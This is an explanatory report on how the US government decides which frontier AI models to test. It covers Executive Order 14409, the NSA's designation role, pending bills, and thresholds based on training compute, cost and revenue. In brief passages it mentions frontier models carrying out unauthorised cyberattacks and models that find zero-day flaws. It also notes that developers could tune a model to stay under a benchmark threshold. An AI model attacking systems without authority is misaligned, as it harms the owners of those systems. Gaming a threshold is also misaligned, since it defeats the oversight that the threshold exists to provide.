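# Who decides which AI models the US government tests: thresholds for frontier models and the division of authority among federal agencies

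## The question and the state of US policy in December 2026

US government agencies test frontier AI models, the most capable systems, for dangerous abilities, usually before developers release them. As of early December 2026, no Act of Congress requires this testing or assigns it to a department. Testing is based on agreements between developers and agencies and, since June 2026, on President Donald Trump's Executive Order 14409, which gives the Director of the National Security Agency (NSA) the authority to decide which models count as "covered". Members of Congress have introduced bills that would divide the work differently, and several would make review compulsory.

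### Frontier models and the reasons to test them early

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable level of its time. A general-purpose model can draft letters, write software and answer chemistry questions, whereas a narrower one might only read X-rays. Last year's frontier model may be ordinary today, so a law that used the word "frontier" without defining it would leave developers unsure which models it covered. Writers at Just Security, an online law journal, call the term "a bit of tech jargon with its own sketchy origin story". Two years ago the public knew AI mainly for looking things up and making images, as the Associated Press recalled in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). Today's frontier models solve complex, multistep problems on their own, and some have carried out cyberattacks that nobody authorised.

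Developers train a model on enormous quantities of data without choosing its abilities one by one, so someone has to test it to find out what it can do. Evaluation means testing a model for dangerous abilities or failures, which is separate from deciding what to do about the results. Pre-release access means the government can use a model before the developer gives it to partners or the public. The timing matters because attackers and defenders get a released model on the same day. If the developer also publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), nobody can recall the copies.

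The standard example is Mythos, a model that Anthropic, one of the leading US developers, announced in April 2026. According to *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, the company described Mythos as able to find and exploit "zero-day" vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser. These are flaws that the software's maker does not yet know about and so has had no time to repair. Anthropic kept the model from the public and gave it to roughly 50 organisations, under the name Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their own software first.

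R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* (2026) reports that in the first month, Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in a single version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as an earlier Anthropic model had found. Cloudflare, which runs much of the web's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical in severity. Together, the partners found more than 10,000 serious zero-days, and an attacker who had the same tool first would have found the same flaws.

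Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called an urgent meeting with the heads of large financial firms. OpenAI soon released a comparable model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, also only to selected users. Both companies had acted cautiously, but they had decided for themselves who would get the tools and when. According to CSIS, the episode showed clearly that developers, rather than the federal government, were setting the pace of both the technology and the policy debate.

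Few people in this debate reject early testing outright. Michelle De Mooy, a policy consultant and sharp critic of the present arrangements, grants in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026) that pre-release security review is reasonable in principle, since governments have long reviewed technologies with both civilian and military uses. People agree less about what testing can achieve. Semafor's *View* on the subject argues that there is little prospect of anyone certifying a model as "safe", and that the real benefit is a head start for the government on new means of cyber attack and defence. That aim is narrower than protecting the public from every danger a model may pose, and it favours a different kind of tester.

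A second example emerged in early December. OpenAI and Anthropic had used unreleased models to find weaknesses in encryption and had alerted the government, Business Today reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic uncover encryption weaknesses in cryptography using unreleased AI*. Federal officials referred to the findings on December 2 when they called for a faster move to post-quantum cryptography, a family of encryption methods based on different mathematics. The companies presented the episode as a reason to test models before release. It also shows a limit of any review that begins shortly before release, because the companies made the discoveries with models that no outside customer had yet used.

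### Four decisions that the debate runs together

Arguments about whether Washington should "vet" AI usually bundle several decisions into one. With cars the bundling does little harm, because the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration both crashes the test vehicles and writes the national safety standards. With AI models, different bodies could take each of these decisions:

1. What rule defines a covered model? The rule sets a threshold, a measurable line above which a model or developer falls under review. Designers have proposed lines based on training compute (the total number of arithmetic operations used to train the model), on money, and on what the model can do in tests.
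2. Who applies the rule to a given model? The official decision that a particular model is covered is its designation.
3. Who tests the model? Candidates include a civilian laboratory, an intelligence agency and private auditors.
4. Who may act on the result? Acting could mean delaying the release, attaching conditions to it or forbidding it. It could also mean nothing more than sending the developer a list of flaws.

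The American AI Security Act, a bill from Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, would separate writing the rules from testing the models. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the Commerce Department would write the regulations for covered models in coordination with the Defense Department and the NSA. The NSA would have 30 days, with a possible extension of another 30, to test the models for abilities that could enable serious cyber threats or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Developers would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before releasing a model, which would also give the NSA much of the control over release. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model.

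Trump's order gives no official the power to stop a release. The NSA Director makes the designation, and developers can offer access for up to 30 days. People who complain that "the NSA now licenses AI" and people who reply that "the NSA only runs a benchmark" may be talking about different decisions.

Separating the decisions also shows where people disagree. Gottheimer says outside testing organisations lack the capacity and the security clearances to replace a government review. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), two of the other bills before Congress would still rely on independent organisations for the testing, while leaving the government the power to block a dangerous model. The two sides disagree about the third decision but are fairly close on the fourth.

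The decisions constrain one another. If the threshold is an amount of computing or money, a developer can tell from its own records whether it is covered. But a threshold based on ability requires some testing before designation, so whoever runs those first tests has a large say in who is covered. The present order uses an ability threshold, which is one reason the choice of the NSA matters so much.

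### Orders, statutes, rules and voluntary review

The legal form of a policy determines whom it binds and how long it lasts. A statute is a law that both houses of Congress pass and the President signs, or that Congress enacts over a veto by a two-thirds vote in each house. It can put new duties on private companies, create an agency, set penalties and remain in force after the President leaves office.

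An agency rule, or regulation, ranks one step below a statute. Congress authorises a department by statute to fill in the details of a policy. The department normally publishes a draft and takes comments before issuing the final rule, which has the force of law. In November 2026, Commerce issued an interim rule to close a loophole through which Chinese developers rented restricted chips in overseas data centres (Lau, Frame and colleagues 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). It could do so because Congress had already given it power over exports. A department that writes a rule without such authority can expect to lose in court.

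An executive order is an instruction from the President to the officials under him. He can use one to have the NSA build a set of tests, but not to make a company hand over a model unless a statute already gives him that power. Just Security points out that Trump invoked no such statute in his June order. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), expressly says that it does not authorize mandatory licensing. It also limits the agencies to money that Congress has appropriated and gives nobody a right to sue over how they carry it out.

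A president can also easily undo an executive order. Joe Biden signed one on AI safety in October 2023, with some tasks similar to those in the 2026 order, and Trump rescinded it on January 20, 2025, the day he took office. In *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Congressional Research Service describes this history and takes no side on whether Congress should now replace the 2026 order with binding requirements. It lists ways a voluntary scheme could leave gaps: major developers might decline to take part, the criteria might be too narrow, or the review might be too short to find the problem.

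A review is legally voluntary if a developer can refuse it without penalty, but a legal commentary on Mondaq (2026) warned in June that the risk of national security scrutiny and damage to a company's reputation could make participation hard to avoid in practice. Critics on both sides of American politics call such an arrangement de facto licensing. The right-of-centre Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) made this charge in June, and the left-of-centre Center for American Progress repeated it in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). Critics could point to events such as the nineteen-day shutdown of Anthropic's newest models under an export control order. That order used a different legal power from the voluntary framework, but a developer deciding whether to cooperate has reason to consider both.

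### The federal bodies involved

Some of these bodies have new names because Trump ordered the executive branch in September 2026 to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

- The Commerce Department controls exports of sensitive technology and houses the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurements and technical standards.
- CAISI, a small centre within NIST, develops tests for advanced AI and supports standards; its last director resigned in July, as Axios reported in *Scoop* (2026), and the head of NIST has stood in since.
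- The NSA, part of the Defense Department (which the administration calls the Department of War), gathers foreign signals intelligence and works on cybersecurity; its deputy director said in August that it wanted access to "all" AI models, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*.
- The Department of Homeland Security includes the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which directs the defence of civilian federal networks and helps the operators of hospitals, utilities and other critical infrastructure.
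- The Treasury leads a clearinghouse in which agencies and companies are to share and repair software vulnerabilities found with AI.
- The Energy Department runs the national laboratories and has a part in securing data centres and advanced AI under a presidential memorandum of June 2026.
- The National Cyber Director, in the White House, coordinates cybersecurity policy across the departments.
- The White House science office advises the President on technology, and the NSA Director must consult the President's science adviser on covered models.
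- The Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, oversees the intelligence agencies from outside the White House staff and has become the administration's AI "czar": he leads its Super Intelligence Force with three other officials, as CNN set out in *Trump announces leadership of AI task force* (2026).

### The position in the first week of December

The threshold for a covered model and the benchmarks behind it are secret. The White House finished the wider framework by its August 1 deadline but declined to publish it, although it is not classified (Constantin 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). In mid-October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026) still counted the list of covered models among the unknowns. Neither the agencies nor the companies have to disclose that a review took place or release its results (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models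 remains hidden*). The Super Intelligence Force is working through a separate voluntary accord that six companies signed in September. It met them on December 3, and they agreed to hire external auditors by December 31 and to aim for a board-level review of their compliance by the end of January (CNA 2026, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*). The task force's report on the risks and opportunities of AI is due around the start of February, 120 days after Trump announced the group. In Congress, Hashim and colleagues count three serious bills on frontier AI, two of them new that week. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. None is likely to move far before January 2027, when Democrats take over both houses with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Those majorities are well short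 of the two-thirds needed to override a veto, and the Associated Press notes that Trump has bristled at anything that might hold the industry back.

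## Setting the threshold by training compute

The first rules to single out frontier models, in Washington in 2023 and Brussels in 2024, identified them by the amount of compute used in training. The June 2026 order instead uses a benchmark of cyber abilities, as Just Security explains. Laws in the European Union and California still rely on training compute, and anyone designing a US statute has to decide whether to use it, if only to choose which models to test.

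### Counting the operations

The unit of training compute is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one addition or multiplication of the kind of numbers computers use for decimals. A threshold in FLOP is a total for the whole training process, not a rate like FLOP per second, which measures a chip's speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week at that speed.

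There are two common ways to estimate the total for a model. One starts from the model's design and uses a rule of thumb:

C ≈ 6ND

Here C is the compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters (the model's weights) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Passing a token through the model takes roughly two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to correct the parameters afterwards takes about four more.

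Meta trained the largest version of its Llama 3.1 model, with 405 billion parameters, on 15.6 trillion tokens. The rule gives 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. That is nearly four times the European threshold of 10^25 and well below the American figure of 10^26.

The other method calculates training compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by each chip's top speed, the share of that speed achieved in practice, and the running time in seconds. For example, 50,000 chips that are each capable of 10^15 operations a second, running at 40% utilisation, would together perform 2 × 10^19 operations a second. They would reach 10^26 operations after five million seconds, or about 58 days. They would pass 10^25 in under six days and 10^23 in less than an hour and a half.

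*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission, compared 23 pairs of estimates from the two methods and found that they differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. It suggests that developers report both figures and that regulators use the geometric mean. A difference of this size seldom matters when the thresholds are a factor of ten apart, but it could determine whether a model close to a threshold falls above or below it.

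### Why regulators chose compute first

A regulator who wants to act before a model's release can use training compute as a measure, because a developer has to budget for tens of thousands of chips before training starts. Erben and colleagues estimate that a developer would normally know one to three weeks before the main training run begins that a model will cross a threshold. Other measures are available later, because the number of users is unknown until after release and test results require a model that is at least partly trained.

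Training compute is also a rough indicator of a model's ability. Researchers have found that a language model's error in predicting the next token falls predictably as training compute increases, a relationship known as a scaling law. Lower error tends to go with better performance on useful tasks, and a more capable model can do more damage if misused. Heim and Koessler call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk because the correlations between compute and error, error and ability, and ability and risk are all imperfect.

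A compute threshold also leaves small developers alone. Heim and Koessler estimated that chip time would cost about $70 million for a training run of 10^26 FLOP and about $7 million for one of 10^25. They used a 2024 rental price that they considered optimistic, and left out staff and earlier experiments. Few startups or university laboratories would cross the higher threshold by accident. In 2024, Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argued against proposals to drop compute and measure dangerous abilities directly. It said this would require expensive tests on every new model, including thousands that nobody had reason to worry about, and that the largest companies could afford those tests most easily.

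A developer would also find it hard to evade a compute threshold by training less, because a smaller run with the same methods would usually produce a worse model. With a benchmark threshold, it might tune a model to stay under the score without losing much ability. A cloud company that rents out the chips could check the developer's compute figure against its own records without seeing the model, although Erben and colleagues note that obtaining those records might require new legal powers.

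### The thresholds at 10^23, 10^25 and 10^26

Three numbers recur in the debate, and two of them have served more than one purpose.

| Threshold in FLOP | Instrument | Position in December 2026 | What crossing it triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequences | US executive order of October 2023 | Revoked | Nothing; formerly reports to the government |
| 10^23, for models that generate language, or images or video from text | European Commission guidelines | In use | Technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of training data |
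| 10^25 | EU AI Act | In force | Notice to the Commission, evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity |
| 10^26 | US executive order of October 2023 | Revoked | Nothing; formerly reports to the government |
| 10^26 | California's SB 53 | In force | Public transparency reports and incident reports, with further duties for developers with large revenues |

Biden's order set the general threshold above the training compute of every model then known, to give the government early notice of the next generation. Developers had to tell the government about training runs they were planning, describe how they protected the weights, and share the results of red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke dangerous behaviour). As of July 2024, according to Heim and Koessler, no developer had officially reported a model above the threshold of 10^26 operations. The order also told the Commerce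 Secretary to keep the technical conditions up to date, but Trump revoked the order in January 2025, ending the reporting scheme before the threshold had been tested much in practice.

The threshold was lower for biological models because they are much smaller. Heim and Koessler estimated that specialised biological tools generally need about a hundredth of the compute of general-purpose models, but doubted that scaling laws held well enough in biology to justify a compute threshold at all. *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) cites xTrimoPGLM, a biological model that exceeded the threshold sixfold without appearing notably more dangerous than its predecessors. A developer could also avoid the lower threshold by keeping biological sequences to less than half of the training data. It probably would not have applied to Galactica-120B, which has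 some ability to work with such sequences but was trained mostly on other data.

In 2024, European legislators targeted models already at the frontier as well as those beyond it. Under the AI Act, a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to match the most advanced models and therefore to pose "systemic risk". Erben and colleagues think the number was probably meant to capture the leading models at the time of drafting. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will cross the threshold, but may argue in the same notice that the model lacks the relevant abilities. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to enforce these duties with fines.

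The European Commission chose 10^23 FLOP as a simple way to identify general-purpose models, not for reasons related to biology. It started from a passage in the AI Act about models with at least a billion parameters. By the 6ND rule, a billion parameters and 10^23 FLOP imply about 17 trillion tokens of training text. Under the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the threshold is only indicative, so a model that only transcribes speech is excluded even at 10^24 FLOP because it cannot do a wide range of tasks. The Commission had proposed a lower threshold, but raised it after deciding that the smaller examples were research models from universities and nonprofits.

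In 2024 California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill with a compute threshold of 10^26, and questioned whether a model's cost and compute were the right basis for regulating it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which experts prepared at his request, was more accepting of thresholds. It argued that risk varies continuously, so any threshold will be imperfect and a useful one has to be a compromise between what deserves scrutiny and what someone can measure. SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, kept the 10^26 threshold and counts compute from later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run.

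### How many models cross each threshold

Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, keeps the most detailed public record of training compute. It lists 33 models at or above 10^25 FLOP and another 22 that it believes fall below that level but cannot confidently rule out. The list stops in mid-2025, so the number of models above 10^25 FLOP is certainly higher today. Only two of its estimates exceed 10^26 FLOP, at 4.6 × 10^26 for xAI's Grok-3 and a more speculative 1.5 × 10^26 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

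Such counts involve a good deal of guesswork because many developers do not publish the size of their models or training data. When they don't, Epoch infers compute from benchmark scores. Its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average when it tested this method on models of known compute. Claude 3 Opus, at an estimated 1.6 × 10^25, could therefore be on either side of the European threshold. Epoch did not estimate compute from scores for reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1. A regulator with the power to ask for developers' records would have to guess much less.

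Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 in its central scenario, roughly 10 in a conservative one and 80 in an aggressive one. The central projection rises to 235 by 2030. These figures count distinct training runs, so DeepSeek-R1 and the DeepSeek-V3 model it was built on count as one. A law that counted each released version separately would cover more models. Epoch also found at least 324 models above 10^23 in May 2025, fewer than half of which were notable enough for its forecasts.

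*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts 165 models above 10^25 and 81 above 10^26 by the end of 2028, though the range for the lower threshold is wide, from 103 to 306. It too finds that the number of models added each year keeps growing.

Compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026. At that rate, a threshold set at today's frontier will be at a tenth of the frontier in about 17 months. The largest training run that Epoch AI knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, five times the California threshold and fifty times the European one. If Biden's order were still in force unamended, its threshold, which was chosen to give warning of a few future models, would now probably cover about thirty.

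### Hooker's critique and the "first filter" reply

The most thorough critique of compute thresholds came in July 2024 from Sara Hooker, then head of the research arm of the model developer Cohere, who called them "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She objected that no government had explained why it chose 10^25 or 10^26 rather than a larger or smaller number. She doubted that any could, since researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities appear at which scale. Some known harms, such as toxic output and the leaking of private training data, increase with model size even among models well below either threshold. Compute thresholds also treat two models trained with the same compute as equally risky, even if only one has had any safety training.

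Heim and Koessler, then both at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, accepted much of this evidence but thought Hooker had misjudged what the thresholds were for. They argued that compute should serve only as a first filter. Regulators would use it to choose which models to ask about and test, and the test results would then determine what safeguards the developer needs. They compared this to the US Environmental Protection Agency checking whether a contaminant exceeds some concentration before starting a full risk assessment. The consequences of crossing a threshold should be milder when the measure is cruder. Biden's order mostly required reports, and the European rule lets a developer contest the presumption, so both roughly fit this approach.

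This more modest case has held up well. Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), from the leading developers' industry body, likewise describes compute as "at best" an initial filter. But Hooker's objection still applies, because a filter can miss a dangerous model, which nobody may then test at all. That error is more serious than selecting a harmless model, which wastes some of the government's and the developer's time on tests. The case for compute therefore depends on how many dangerous models can be built below the threshold, and whether building them is getting easier.

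### Better methods and smaller models

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute, through cleaner data, better model designs and improved training methods. Hooker tracked the best models of up to 13 billion parameters on a public leaderboard and found that their average score rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. Llama-3 8B easily outperformed Falcon 180B, a model more than twenty times its size.

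Comparing models by size can mislead because training compute also depends on the amount of training text. A small model trained on a lot of text can use more compute than a large one trained on little. Llama-3 8B took about 7 × 10^23 FLOP to train, while Falcon 180B, with about 3.5 trillion training tokens, took nearly 4 × 10^24 by the 6ND rule. Llama-3 8B outperformed Falcon 180B with about a twentieth of the parameters but about a fifth of the compute.

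How much efficiency gains matter depends on what the threshold is meant to catch. If the government wants to see a new ability when it first appears, they do limited harm. Erben and colleagues observe that developers have tended to put the savings into larger training runs, so the most capable models have remained among those trained with the most compute. If the government wants to catch every model with that ability, it has to keep lowering the threshold each year. The threshold would then cover more developers with less money, particularly since, according to Epoch, the performance that a dollar buys in AI chips has been rising by 49% a year.

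Mythos shows why both aims have some appeal. The first model with its hacking abilities needs urgent attention. A second developer might later reach the same level with a fraction of the compute, and by then defenders may or may not have repaired the flaws the first model found. Heim and Koessler cite this kind of adaptation by defenders as a reason a threshold might need to rise over time, even as efficiency gains push it down.

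Compute thresholds have another weakness when a review focuses on one danger, as the NSA's does on cyber attack. Erben and colleagues report that compute is somewhat useful for predicting a model's average score over many tasks but unreliable for any single task. A specialised hacking model might fall well below a threshold suited to general-purpose models.

### Reinforcement learning and compute spent in use

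In their 2024 defence of compute thresholds, Heim and Koessler assumed that most training compute went into pre-training, the long initial run in which a model learns to predict text. They advised regulators to count only that part, because later fine-tuning usually added around 1% and remeasuring each new version would be inconvenient. They acknowledged estimates that improvements made after pre-training could be worth as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute, but suggested allowing for this when choosing the threshold.

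Reinforcement learning has since made the advice look dated. In this kind of training, a model attempts problems, and the developer's software adjusts it to make successful attempts more likely. DeepSeek used roughly 20% of R1's training compute after pre-training, mostly to improve the model's reasoning. Erben and colleagues say they would not have predicted this shift a year earlier. Their study, which Heim co-wrote, recommends almost the opposite of his earlier position. It would have developers count all compute that contributes directly to updating the final model, but allow them to leave out the details of minor techniques that together use less than 20% of the total.

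Deciding which computation to count is difficult, and the choice can greatly change the total. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing program of 2017, learned by playing against itself. Generating each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, roughly 540 times the 10^11 or so needed to learn from it. Erben and colleagues would count both because the games depended on the program's state at the time. Language-model developers have begun to use similar methods, so a law that counted only the learning step could miss most of the computation.

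Training thresholds also leave out compute used after training. A finished model can often solve harder problems if it generates a longer chain of reasoning or produces many answers and selects the best. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, finds that the European Act and the revoked US order both base their thresholds on training and do not cover this inference compute. He gives a hypothetical example of an ability that would require 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass, but perhaps only 10^24 in one that uses more compute to answer. Heim and Koessler had expected such improvements to amount to less than several generations of progress in models. Ansari would keep the training threshold as a preliminary screen and add separate controls on deployment.

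*The Closing Window* (2026) suggests that if a model needs a huge amount of inference to become dangerous, perhaps only the owners of large computing clusters can supply it, and governments could monitor those clusters. That protection may not last, because Epoch AI estimates that the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. An attack that requires a data centre one year may need far less the next.

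### Distillation and the limits of one training run

A developer can also use distillation, which means training a smaller "student" model on the outputs of a larger, stronger "teacher". The student may then perform far better than its own training compute would suggest. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) treats distillation as one of the main ways a model of comparable ability could stay below a threshold.

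Regulators could add some of the teacher's compute to the student's total, but there is no agreement on how much. An explanatory recital in the European Act includes the compute used to generate synthetic training data. Erben and colleagues would exclude it if the data could be reused. They would count the compute a teacher uses to produce detailed probabilities during the student's own training, but not the compute it uses to write answers that anyone could use to train any model. This rule is workable, but it leaves out the very case in which a developer buys or copies a strong model's answers and trains on them with little compute.

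Modified models cause a similar problem. The Commission gives a company that modifies someone else's model a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, so a company could use more compute than the entire European threshold to modify that model without becoming responsible for the result as its provider. The rule spares the many businesses that make small adjustments, as the Commission intended, but it is less suited to a period in which modest additional training can produce large gains. Erben and colleagues cite a model of 1.3 billion parameters whose score on a standard mathematics test rose from 45% to 68% with only about 2% more compute.

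Hooker raises the same problem for systems that combine several models, where the threshold could apply to each model or to their total compute. The total can exaggerate a system's ability, because a developer that merges two trained models doubles the compute on paper without doubling the ability. Legislators have to choose a convention, since no measurement will settle these questions. Erben and colleagues warn that any convention will encourage developers to favour designs that score well under it.

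### Fixed and moving thresholds

Critics and defenders of compute thresholds have moved closer to agreeing that a number written permanently into law will go out of date. Hooker proposed a threshold that adjusts to a percentile of the models released each year, combined with an index of other measures so that compute is not the only criterion. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds*, a policy primer based partly on her essay, also urges governments to consider dynamic thresholds and to define more clearly how to count FLOP.

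Erben and colleagues recommend raising the European threshold to 10^26, reviewing it twice a year and using it to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They also mention a formula that would set it at a tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run. With Grok 4 as the largest known run, the formula gives 5 × 10^25, half the recommended threshold. And if Epoch's central forecast is about right, more than 20 models already exceed 10^26. Someone would have to decide whether the threshold should keep the testers' workload manageable or stay a constant distance from the frontier.

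A moving threshold would make it harder for developers, who plan years ahead, to know whether a future model will be covered. A model might also drop out of review because competitors had trained bigger ones, even though it had become no safer. A more practical obstacle in the United States is that the government may not know the size of the largest training run, which it needs to set a threshold relative to that run. No federal order has required developers to report this since January 2025. The NSA can use its benchmark to measure a model once it has access, but under the voluntary framework a developer need not tell the government that it has begun a very large training run.

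## Setting the threshold by cost, revenue or company size

A threshold can also apply to a company. US banking law treats any bank with $250 billion or more in assets as "systemically important", and the Federal Reserve supervises it more closely whatever loans it makes. A similar AI law would bring a developer under review once it earned or spent more than a set amount. Lawmakers and developers have proposed thresholds based on the cost of training a model, the developer's annual revenue and its annual research spending. Training cost is a measure of the model rather than the company, but it raises many of the same accounting problems as the other two.

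### The case for covering companies

The fullest argument is in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper that Dean Ball co-wrote before joining the White House science office. The paper uses "entity-based regulation" to mean rules that apply to the developer rather than to particular models or uses.

They argue that technical measures of models go out of date quickly. OpenAI's o1-mini, released in 2024, almost certainly fell below the 10^26 compute threshold, yet it outperformed many frontier models at mathematics and coding. A regulator could keep revising the definition, but each revision would raise new questions, such as whether to count failed training runs or what to do about a model that keeps learning after release. The companies at the frontier and their budgets change more slowly, and a legislator without technical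 training can follow both.

Much of the risk also lies outside any single model. A developer might guard a training method so badly that a foreign government steals it, or hire someone who sabotages its safety systems. It might also own a highly capable autonomous agent that lacks knowledge of how to make biological weapons and a much weaker model that has it. The two could be dangerous together even if neither was alone. Testing one model would reveal none of these risks, but a regulator with authority over the company could ask about its research and security as a whole.

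Covering companies also avoids having to define a "new model", which is hard when developers constantly adjust and combine old ones. A covered developer would report regularly on any major new abilities or dangerous tendencies it had found in the models it was training, storing or using, including those it did not plan to release. But a government laboratory could not tell from a list of covered companies which of their models to test, so a testing programme would still need a rule for choosing models.

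Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. They estimate that five to ten US firms are at the frontier.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* had taken the opposite view a month earlier, calling generic developer-level thresholds "generally undesirable". Small companies can build influential models, as DeepSeek did, and Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI are fairly small by headcount. A company-wide measure may miss such developers while covering a huge firm from another industry that is only experimenting with AI. Counting only AI research spending, as Ball and Ramakrishnan would, largely avoids covering such firms. It does less to include small developers, because a lean one could build a powerful model for under $1 billion.

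They accept that their approach might be inadequate if dangerous abilities spread to many developers behind the frontier, and write that they "do not have any very good answer" for that case. Even then, they would want special rules for the leading firms and heavy spending to protect critical infrastructure.

### Training cost

California's vetoed SB 1047 paired its compute threshold with a minimum training cost of $100 million. Legislators added the cost test in response to critics who complained that cheaper computing would bring more and more models above a fixed number of operations.

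A developer that owns its chips has no rental bill, so a regulator would have to price the training run at market rates. Suppose a run takes 47.5 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, it costs $95 million, just under the $100 million threshold. If a shortage pushes the rate up to $2.20, the same run costs $104.5 million and the model is covered. If the rate falls to $1.40, the run costs $66.5 million, and the developer could use about 50% more computing before reaching the threshold. The law would have to specify whose prices to use and from what date.

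As computing gets cheaper, a fixed cost threshold exempts larger training runs from review each year, including runs by developers catching up with a model that had needed review. If the computing that a dollar buys grows by 49% a year, as Epoch AI estimates for chips, the $95 million run would cost about $64 million after one year and $43 million after two. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 price of roughly $70 million for 10^26 operations, $100 million paid for 1.4 × 10^26 operations, and two years later it would pay for about 3.2 × 10^26.

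Legislators also have to decide which costs count. In *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds*, Appenzeller and Perault (2025) estimate that up to 90% of a model's true cost comes before the final training run, in experiments, data preparation and failed attempts. On that estimate, a model with a $95 million final run could have cost $950 million to develop. They also cite a small model that DeepSeek made by training one of Meta's open models on reasoning examples. The final run probably cost less than $1,000, but all the research behind it at both companies may have cost close to $1 billion.

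*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) warns that developers can keep much of the development process from regulators if they are allowed to count only the training that led directly to the final model. To check a count that also included discarded work, an auditor would need cloud invoices, payroll records and logs from the developer's own computing clusters. A cloud company could confirm how many chips it rented out, but often not which model they were used for.

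### Annual revenue

California's SB 53 applies its heavier duties to "large frontier developers". These are developers that have trained or begun training a model using more than 10^26 operations and that, together with their affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. An earlier version of the bill set the revenue threshold at $100 million. According to a California Assembly analysis, legislators raised it to address opposition to the bill.

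Revenue is the easiest of the three figures to verify. Listed companies publish audited accounts, and large private ones usually prepare them for investors or lenders, although a regulator would need legal authority to demand the private companies' accounts. Calculating revenue still involves some accounting judgement. If customers pay $600 million for a model through a cloud company that keeps a fifth, the developer could report revenue of $600 million or $480 million.

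A revenue test can miss a developer that builds a dangerous model before it sells anything. Under AGORA's copy of *California SB 53* (2025), a laboratory that had raised $5 billion, had no revenue and trained a model with 3 × 10^26 operations would have only the basic reporting duties. It would not have to publish a safety framework or send the state summaries of the risks from using the model internally. If it then earned $3 billion in 2027, the heavier duties would begin only in 2028.

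*More on SB 53*, a newsletter critique written before the bill passed, objects that a model is no safer just because a lean startup trained it, and that thresholds can distort the growth of firms close to them. It also notes that about 9,100 US companies have sales above $500 million, including banks, hospital systems and retailers. Few of these have any prospect of training a model above 10^26 operations, so the compute condition excludes most of them.

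### Research spending and Anthropic's framework

A test based on research spending would catch the laboratory with $5 billion and no customers, provided it spent the money fast enough. In July 2025, Anthropic's *The need for transparency in frontier AI* floated two alternatives: annual revenue of around $100 million, or research or capital spending of around $1 billion a year. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a fuller proposal, its *Advanced AI Framework*, which would cover developers that meet both of these conditions:

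- they develop models that take more than 10^25 FLOP to train;
- their annual revenue from AI is above $500 million, or their yearly budget for AI research and development is above $1 billion.

The compute condition excludes companies, such as banks, that have large revenues but no large model. The spending alternative means that a well-funded laboratory can be covered even if it has no sales. A government agency would review the criteria at least once a year. Anthropic expects that dangerous models may eventually need less computing power, and says a threshold based on what models can do may then make sense.

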